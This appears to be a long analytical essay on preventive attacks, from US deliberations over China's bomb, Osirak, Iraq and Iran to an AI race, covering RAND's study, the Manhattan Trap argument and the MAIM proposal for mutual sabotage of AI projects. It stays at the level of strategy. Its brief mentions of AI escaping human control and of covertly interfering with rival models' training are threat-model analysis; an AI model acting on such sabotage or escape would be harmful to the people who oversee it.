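Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did more than anyone to make the case against an attack. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. American forces could devastate China, which could not reach the United States with its own weapons. He therefore expected China's leaders to use nuclear weapons first only if the mainland came under serious attack. The likely damage was political, since China's neighbours might feel pressure to accommodate it. Johnson thought the United States could limit this by reassuring its allies and keeping strong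 conventional forces nearby.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the Air Force had created, also expected China to be cautious, but others did not. In October 1964, as Burr records, a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. In terms of the preventive-war model, the two sides disagreed about Δ, the size of the shift in power, and the time over which it mattered.

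Robert Johnson then studied the attack itself. His top-secret paper of April 1964, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, accepted that American bombers could put the known plants out of action without nuclear weapons. He doubted that this would achieve enough:

- The United States had identified two production sites, Baotou and Lanzhou. At least two other areas might contain plutonium plants, and a complete set of photographs would still leave doubt about what they had missed.
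- A successful attack would stop production for perhaps four or five years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, in worse conditions.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- An attack would contradict the American campaign, already under way, to persuade Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would matter little.

He thought covert action was politically easier, though perhaps not technically possible. A team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs could do great damage at one plant, but attacks on several plants would have to be almost simultaneous.

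Destroying the programme would also have given India, and perhaps later Japan, less reason to seek nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, later argued that Robert Johnson had given this benefit too little weight. He also argued that losing two or three cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

On 15 September 1964, Bundy, Rusk, the Secretary of Defense and the head of the CIA agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They might attack China's nuclear plants if fighting broke out for another reason. President Johnson approved the decision the same day and also approved approaching Moscow again. Ten days later, Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either of their countries, which effectively ended the discussion.

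It is unclear how far Robert Johnson's analysis influenced the president, who received short summaries and may never have seen the full study. The president had other reasons for caution, since he was running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

### What American intelligence missed

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts examined the debris and found that the bomb had used enriched uranium. They had assumed it would use plutonium, as every earlier nuclear power had in its first test.

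The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou. In 1963 American officials judged from photographs that the plant had room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages it would need to make weapons-grade material, but it was months away from producing enough for a bomb. Robert Johnson's study still described it as incomplete in April 1964, three months after it had produced its first satisfactory enriched uranium. Analysts also mistook a nuclear fuel component plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The commando raid that Chiang and Kennedy discussed would therefore have left Lanzhou, the most important plant, untouched.

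US estimates of when China would first test a nuclear weapon were wrong in both directions. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, reproduce an Air Force paper with an estimate that China might test in late 1961. In August 1964, seven weeks before the test, the CIA expected it to happen after the end of the year. An attack timed by the first estimate would have come years before it was needed, and one timed by the second would have come too late.

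Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China announced on the day of the test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not begin the military campaign against its neighbours that Kennedy had feared. This is strong evidence that the alarmists were wrong about Δ, although nobody can be sure how much American deterrence contributed. Concern about proliferation was better founded, and it pushed the United States towards a general treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk said in late 1963 that American interest in such a treaty was 95 per cent because of China.

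### Osirak: a delay that produced a bomb programme

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The UN Security Council condemned the raid. Defenders of the raid argue that it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. They point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, or when a US-led coalition drove it out the following year.

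Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, gives a more mixed assessment. It finds that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and started a covert one because of it. Without the reactor, Iraq had to use a harder and slower method, and the programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

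The raid may well have delayed the first bomb Iraq could have built using Osirak, but Iraq might never have tried to build one there, or might have tried only much later. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel destroyed a capability but also led Iraq to decide to use whatever capability remained to build a bomb. That would be worse than the failed attack in the worked example, which left the attacker no worse off later than if it had waited.

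The covert programme was also harder to monitor. Its extent surprised UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The war and the inspections stopped the programme, but both followed from Saddam Hussein's decision to invade Kuwait, which Israel could not have relied on in 1981. In a later article, Braut-Hegghammer asks what an attacker intends to do with the time it gains. Of the three options she lists, she thinks that in Iraq between 1991 and 2003 more strikes were largely ineffectual, containment crumbled and regime change was disastrous.

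Syria is a better example for supporters of such raids. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped build there, and Syria has not replaced it.

### Iraq in 2003: attacking a programme that did not exist

In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, which it justified largely by the danger from Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. American search teams later found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

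*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) explains how preventive war can happen even if governments reason carefully. Earlier models took a state's rise as given, for example as a result of economic growth, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If everyone can see that decision, a rival's threat of war deters the state from arming, and there is peace. A state that can hide the decision may try to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

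An invented example, simpler than their model, shows the steps. A government can build a bomb in secret. It would gain 10 from having the bomb and lose 1 by developing it. Its rival would lose 10 if the government got the bomb. The rival can prevent this by starting a war, in which the rival would lose 3 and the government 10. If there is a programme, the rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding proof, and attacks if it does.

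If the rival never attacked without proof, the government would build, because it could expect a gain of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5

If the rival always attacked, the government would not spend money on building, and the rival would be fighting for nothing. Always attacking and never attacking are both unstable, so each side has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium the government builds about 35 per cent of the time. When the rival searches and finds nothing, it lowers its estimate of a hidden programme only from 35 to 30 per cent, because a search would usually miss one. At 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting (0.3 × 10) equals the loss from war, so the rival is indifferent between the two, and in equilibrium it attacks five times out of six. Seven in ten of those attacks hit a country that has no programme.

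In this example, the share of attacks launched without proof that are mistaken is 1 − c/L, where c is the attacker's loss from the war and L is its loss if the bomb appeared. If c were 1 instead of 3, nine in ten of these attacks would be mistaken. A smaller loss from war deters more governments from building, but it also lets the attacker act on weaker suspicion. If better detection raised the chance of finding proof above 45 per cent, governments would no longer gain by building, even against a rival that waited for proof, and there would be no war.

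Debs and Monteiro applied their argument to Iraq in an article for a political science blog, and it fits several features of the case. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, the United States expected to win easily, and UN inspectors had been absent from 1998 until late 2002. When the inspectors returned, they correctly reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but their finding did not prevent the war. American leaders who thought Iraq was good at hiding things had little reason to change their minds. The model cannot establish that this reasoning led to the decision to invade. Officials may also have wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons and read ambiguous intelligence accordingly.

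### Iran: sabotage, then war

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, was an attempt to slow Iran's nuclear programme without a war. It infected the control systems of the enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on to enrich more uranium than before, so the sabotage gained time at most, but it avoided the open conflict that bombing would have risked.

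On 13 June 2025 Israel began a large air campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan and the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire took effect.

Critics immediately compared the campaign with the 1981 raid on Osirak. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, had already used that raid as a warning about miscalculation. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, wrote four days into the bombing that the campaign might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. His title calls the war preemptive, but the war's declared aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb was preventive.

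Iran's enriched uranium was harder to destroy by bombing than its enrichment halls because it could be moved. Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for several bombs if enriched further. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the material was.

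Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that the inspectors' loss of access is dangerous whatever Iran decides, because it makes a hidden programme more attractive to Iran and gives Iran's enemies more reason to attack on suspicion. War broke out again in 2026, so the bombing of 2025 clearly did not settle the dispute. This does not prove that the first attack caused the second, since the hostility between these governments is much older. Historians needed Iraqi sources to learn how the attack on Osirak affected Iraq's intentions, and they have no comparable sources for Iran.

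### When states attack

A few famous cases may be misleading, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their statistical tests found three main factors that made such cases more likely, which were earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and opposed foreign policies.

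The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. It is significant at the 1 per cent level, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Other researchers reproduced the figures from the original data and code in 2020, which confirms the calculation but does not test the design.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. States will risk severe consequences if they believe that a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. The American debate about China partly fits this finding. Kennedy considered an attack while he thought a Chinese bomb intolerable, and the idea lost support as officials came to see the bomb as tolerable. But Robert Johnson and the Joint Chiefs also took retaliation seriously.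 Fuhrmann and Kreps also count serious consideration of an attack alongside actual strikes, so their study may not separate what makes a government consider an attack from what stops it at the last moment. The cases are also few. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts a little more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons.

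In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examine whether attacks work. They define an attack as a government-approved use of force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, with the aim of delaying a bomb. Including raids during wars as well as in peacetime gives researchers more cases, but it makes the results harder to apply to a government at peace. A country already at war can bomb the same site repeatedly and does not have to worry about starting a war.

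Any estimate of how long an attack delayed a programme also depends on a guess about what the target would have done without the attack, as the argument over Osirak shows. The Harvard Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that air strikes do not always produce the result their advocates promise. They may halt a programme temporarily, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

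### What makes an attack feasible

An attack is most likely to succeed against a programme that depends on one or two known sites. Osirak and the Syrian reactor were both single buildings above ground. Iran had spread its work across several sites and put one of them inside a mountain. The Americans had photographs of China's most important plant but misjudged what it could do. This is probably the closest parallel to AI in the Chinese case, because someone looking at photographs of a data centre could make the same mistake.

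The target must also be slow to rebuild. Iraq and Syria had relied on foreign suppliers for their reactors, but Iran makes its own centrifuges. Robert Johnson pointed out that to have a lasting effect on China, an attack would have to destroy its research laboratories and probably kill its scientists and engineers. The laboratories did not look distinctive in photographs, and such an attack would be even harder to justify than one on the plants. AI developers whose models survived an attack could rebuild faster than China could have, if they still had enough computing power to run and improve those models.

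A country risks less by attacking a target that can only retaliate weakly, even if Fuhrmann and Kreps are right that the prospect of strong retaliation often fails to deter an attack. In 1981 Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to Israel. Robert Johnson expected that once China had a stockpile of bombs, an attacker would have to destroy its airfields and missile sites as well as its nuclear plants, and would still be unsure of getting every weapon. He therefore thought an early attack would be militarily easier than a late one. But he could find no justification that other countries were likely to accept for attacking China before it had tested a bomb or attacked anyone.

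## RAND's study of whether an AI race would lead to preventive attack

When Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981, its target was a single reactor above ground, and Iraq had few ways to hit back. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons and many sites that matter to their AI industries. In 2025 Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation studied whether the race for AGI might still lead a state to attack a rival's programme. They treated this as a political question, taking rapid progress towards AGI as given and considering how it would affect relations between states. They concluded that war is improbable in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

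The study first appeared in May 2025 as a working paper, and RAND published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the same year. The main conclusions are the same in both, but one is worded differently. The working paper compared the chances of preventive war in the two situations, while the later version compares the chances of preventive attacks and still describes the probability of war as low. A strike on a single data centre might not start a war, so a reader could accept the low estimate and still expect limited attacks.

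Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, uses "preventive attack" even more broadly in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, most of which Levy would count as alternatives to preventive war.

### The four variables

Burdette and Demelash built their study around four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes these variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025).

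The first variable covers the size, speed and duration of the shift. Burdette and Demelash think the pressure to attack grows when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and grows further if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whichever state develops and adopts AGI first. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

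How well an attack would work depends on what the attacker has to destroy. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models and the people who build them. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

The defender must pay for such protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Protection can also slow the defender's own AI work, and Mueller points out that the more a government values being first, the more serious this delay will seem. Governments with the most to protect may therefore be the least willing to accept these measures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, and to make its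 AI industry more resilient as part of that effort.

A missile strike on a nuclear-armed country risks a devastating response, but a cyberattack or bribing an employee might involve little risk or expense. Mueller notes that good defences do little to deter such attacks, because even a small chance of success may make them worth trying. Threats of retaliation also do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain unidentified.

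The fourth variable Burdette and Demelash consider is whether leaders expect the rival to fight, or to make excessive demands, once it is stronger. The worked example in the first section omitted this variable and assumed that a stronger rival would take everything it could. Let h be the chance that the rival would do either. The benefit of an attack then depends on q·s·h instead of q·s, where q is the chance that the attack stops the shift and s is the chance that the shift is real.

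Suppose the cost of war is 2 and the government is 80 per cent sure of the shift. If it is certain that the rival would exploit its strength, an attack is worthwhile when q is above about 0.67. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would do so, no attack is worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed. If the cost of war is 0.2, the same drop from certainty to a 50 per cent chance raises the required q from about 0.17 to 0.33.

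This still assumes that an attack leaves the rival's intentions unchanged, and the raid on Osirak suggests otherwise. If a failed attack made a rival certain to use its strength, the attacker's gain in each later period would be

s·Δ·(q + h − 1)

where Δ is the share of the stakes it fears losing. With h at one half, an attack that is more likely to fail than succeed leaves the attacker worse off even if the fighting costs nothing. A government that is unsure of its rival's intentions therefore has a strong reason not to make an enemy of it.

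### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash drew their conclusions from three scenarios for preventive military action. Their variables suggest why a state that already had AGI might be more likely to attack than one that feared a rival's monopoly. It would know from experience what AGI could do, while the other state would have to risk war based on a forecast. AGI might also help its owner find targets, break into networks and defend against retaliation, which would raise q and lower the cost.

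If the first state to build AGI can keep its lead without fighting, a state that is behind has more reason to attack before AGI exists, but the leader has little reason to attack afterwards. The leader is most tempted to attack when rivals could soon catch up and force might stop them for good.

The United States faced the temptation to attack the Soviet Union preventively during its atomic monopoly, but did not. An AGI monopolist would face a harder problem in one respect, because the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons in 1946 and China today has many. The monopolist would be in a much stronger position than the United States was only if AGI could also protect it from nuclear retaliation.

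### The Manhattan trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The following month, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for a race to AGI are also reasons for a rival to attack.

The study accepts, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing and examines what follows. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which the study does not try to prove. The other is that governments are reasonably rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. A government that did not believe both would have no need to race.

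Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if AI capabilities rose very quickly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and if superintelligence undermined nuclear deterrence. But if American leaders expect such an advantage, Chinese and Russian leaders can too, and they would then see an American project as a threat to their countries' survival. Katzke and Futerman add that statements by some supporters of an American lead make this fear more reasonable. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

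To stop the project, the rival would have to attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman recognise that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as an American superintelligence. They therefore expect a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber weapons, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would not escalate. They call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

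The RAND researchers also cite a war game in which states that fell behind in the race regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game do not risk their own cities.

A state could race without a serious risk of war, they argue, only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals have not noticed the importance of superintelligence. The race would then lose its purpose, which is to stop them from getting there first.
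- It can hide its progress. This is unlikely because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains, construction and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning. The race would then have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

If rivals can steal the leader's models and research, they can keep up, and the leader gains little from its spending. But preventing theft gives rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also think strict security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in one strike. That concentration would conflict with Burdette and Demelash's advice to disperse the work.

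The two studies agree about most of the logic. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash describe leaders who might "roll the iron dice" of war because they believe both that AGI will permanently leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they can stop it by force without causing a general war that would destroy them anyway. Katzke and Futerman assume the first belief and argue that a leader might reasonably hold the second. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the likelihood of war implies that few leaders would hold both strongly enough to act.

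The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether leaders would expect a limited attack to stay limited. Superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence, but a preventive attack has to come before superintelligence exists, while the other side's nuclear forces still work. The attacker's leaders would have to believe that their opponents cared enough about AI to race for it, but not enough to escalate over it. Katzke and Futerman show that taking that risk could be rational, but they give less reason to think it likely.

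### Could AGI defeat nuclear retaliation?

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory underlies much of this debate, doubts that any form of AI would end nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he argues that AGI, a term he uses for everything from present systems to superintelligence, would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power.

Before nuclear weapons, a state could usually threaten an enemy's population only after defeating its army. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. AGI might make a country far richer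 and its army far better without making it willing to accept more risk than an opponent fighting to survive.

AGI could end this condition only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them. Others think it might, and in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the fear that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers or create a leak-proof missile defence. They cite analysts including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher on whom Katzke and Futerman also rely. Fearon lists countermeasures, several of which do not require AGI.

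| Feared use of AI | Countermeasures that Fearon names |
|---|---|
| Finding submarines, mobile launchers and bombers | Decoys and other deception; bombers hidden or kept airborne; submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy hunters |
| Breaking into nuclear command systems | Stricter isolation from outside networks; strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes |
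| Taking control of missiles in flight | Targets programmed before launch, with no later contact |
| Near-perfect missile defence | Missiles that change course unpredictably; large numbers of decoys; nuclear torpedoes; small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance |

A disarming strike has to succeed against every weapon at nearly the same moment. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real failures might be linked, since one false assumption about enemy submarines could spoil every attack on them. Fearon's own objection is that nobody could reliably estimate the odds, because the plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps that the attacker could never rehearse together under real conditions.

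He also cites Edward Geist, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear war and argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Missile defence would face even worse problems. Russia has already begun developing weapons that missile defences cannot stop, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American defences. An attacker might also smuggle bombs into the country, since governments have failed to stop drug smuggling despite great efforts.

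Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge the limits of superintelligence in this way. They compare humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine.

Fearon gives a partial answer in his chapter. He argues that if analysts may assume AGI has any power that physics allows, no precaution is adequate, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once. He prefers to start with things that even superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, it could not predict which attack a general would choose if he decided by tossing a coin in private. Even if it designed a brilliant weapon, factories would have to build the weapon and soldiers would have to train with it before anyone could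 use it.

Fearon has the stronger case on whether a government could be confident of escaping retaliation. An attacker needs near certainty that no weapon will reach its cities, so a defender only has to create doubt. RAND's work on conventional forces also gives some support to the view that AI could help the side trying to hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, including Burdette, 2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

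Fearon's case is weaker for a period of very rapid change, because a threatened state may not have time to build countermeasures. Some countermeasures would also create new dangers. Missiles that accept no orders after launch cannot be recalled, and bombs hidden in foreign cities could cause a war if someone found them. Fearon accepts that states may compete in dangerous ways to restore their ability to retaliate. He thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

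### What leaders are likely to believe

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders could still act on the opposite belief. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what it can do. If leaders wrongly believe a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they have the same motive to attack as if they were right.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that leaders would go to war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Leaders may also doubt that cyberattacks or strikes on data centres would eliminate a rival's programme. Above all, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless.

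But Rendall and colleagues point out that Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. They think leaders might take that risk again if they expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This would be especially likely if they could see that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better systems at an accelerating pace.

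Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. But a foreign government would probably need spies or stolen data to tell an intelligence explosion from ordinary rapid progress, and it might not find out until it had little time to respond.

American politicians now speak less dismissively of AI, though not necessarily more precisely. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders could take this to mean that the United States expects to dominate them. But the slogan does not show that Trump believes AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, or that he would fight to stop a Chinese project.

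China's leaders may see less need for an attack than Katzke and Futerman's argument implies. Mueller suggests that they might let the United States reach AGI first, steal what they can of its research, and expect to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI that belonged to a private company. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects China to follow American work closely, but it also notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that larger versions of today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

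### Taiwan as a route to war

An AI race could also contribute to a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would add to the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in fighting.

China could also slow the American AI programme without bombing American territory. If it blockaded Taiwan or destroyed the island's chip factories, American developers would lose much of their future supply. Chinese leaders might consider this less likely to cause nuclear retaliation than missile strikes on American data centres. They would still risk war with the United States, and they would lose chips that Chinese companies might want. China's existing claim to Taiwan could also be part of its motive,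 so outsiders would find it hard to tell how much AI had influenced the decision.

Mueller points out that once a war over Taiwan had begun, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Fearon's argument is only partly reassuring here, because he thinks nuclear weapons protect a state's most vital interests better than they protect territory at the margin, and that a country which used AGI first could gain an advantage in fighting for such territory. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the Western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan.

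### The danger of informing leaders

Burdette and Demelash's findings create a problem for anyone who advises governments about AI. If war is more likely when leaders expect AGI to transform the balance of power, then convincing them of this could make war more likely. Clark calls this a trap, and he does not think it is resolved by the common view that governments ought to know about such an important technology. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found a similar pattern in RAND's policy exercises, where participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

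Rendall and colleagues think that complacency about AI may reduce the danger of preventive war but also lead governments to neglect the danger that AI systems escape human control. Warning leaders about loss of control could make them less eager to race, but it could also give them a new reason to attack. A friendly rival might reassure a government that feared only domination, but the rival's good intentions would do little to reassure a government that feared nobody could control superintelligence.

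Governments are also unlikely to stay unaware of AGI, because companies and officials discuss it publicly and intelligence agencies watch foreign laboratories. A leader who first took AGI seriously when a rival seemed close to it would have little time to check the evidence or negotiate. In Powell's theory, such a sudden shift in power is the hardest to settle peacefully. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also contributed to the 2025 collection, considers a long period of uncertainty before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. She argues that a faster and more open race might give governments a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage, another contributor, objects that rapid competition already encourages developers to neglect safety.

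Advisers can reduce the danger of a preventive attack by explaining to leaders why it might fail. If they described only the power of AGI, they would encourage leaders to fear a rival's AGI. In Burdette and Demelash's account, a leader with that fear goes to war only if he also thinks that force would work and that he could avoid a general war. Evidence that models and expertise can survive the loss of data centres would weaken the belief that force would work. Fearon's analysis of nuclear retaliation would make a decisive advantage look less likely and an attack look more dangerous.

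## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Burdette and Demelash advise governments to disperse and harden their data centres, so that rivals see little point in attacking them. Two months before their study appeared, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommended nearly the opposite in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), arguing that the great powers would be safer if each could sabotage the others' most dangerous AI projects and everyone knew it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in reply.

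*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, starts from the commitment problem, since no earlier promise would bind a state that alone possessed superintelligence. It gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. Rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of its superintelligence. Either danger gives them a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they are able to do so because the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. A government that expects sabotage should therefore decide against a bid for dominance, and its rivals would not have to rely on a promise that it cannot credibly make.

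Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

### From espionage to open attack

States would begin with espionage, to learn what a rival was building. If they found a project that frightened them, they could covertly interfere with the training of its models, then launch cyberattacks openly, then physically destroy data centres. Beyond that, they would threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, which comes close to ordinary war. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop and shows how seriously the attacker takes the matter. An attacker unsure whether a mild step will work can try it before a harsher one.

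Hendrycks and Khoja call such attacks preemptive, but a missile strike on a data centre would be preventive in the sense used here.

They expect states to behave like this whether or not anyone plans for it, and they propose several measures to make it less dangerous:

- States should explain in advance which AI activities would provoke which response, and tie each threat to a concrete national security interest.
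- They should keep discussing where the lines lie as the technology changes.
- They should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.
- They should let others check what they are doing, for example by verifying where AI chips are or by using AI to help inspect data centres.

The simplest version needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

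Oscar Delaney's analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where he is a researcher, lists further steps for governments that favour MAIM. They could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into their projects and would be less tempted to use missiles. The second step has a serious drawback, because a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can enter is also easier for other thieves to enter, and Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists.

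### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as a situation states are already approaching and recommends that they preserve it. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also presents it as a strategy for the United States, alongside non-proliferation and investment in American industry. The description and the recommendation need different evidence, because states might sabotage each other's AI projects even if this made everyone less safe, and a stable system of threats might be desirable but never form.

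Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the paper blurred description and recommendation. A defender of the paper, replying beneath their article, agreed that the paper could have been clearer. In this reader's view, the description is that states can cripple each other's largest AI projects and have reason to. The recommendation is that they should keep it that way even if AI comes to need fewer or smaller data centres.

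Delaney later tried to put a number on the prediction. He assumed that the United States leads and that China does the sabotage, and he gave his own confidence in three premises:

1. China expects to lose its standing as a great power, or its government, if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
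3. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will work as described. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), not much lower, that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That would not necessarily mean a world war, since the United States might just keep building under attack. The numbers are one person's judgement, and Delaney acknowledges that the premises are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

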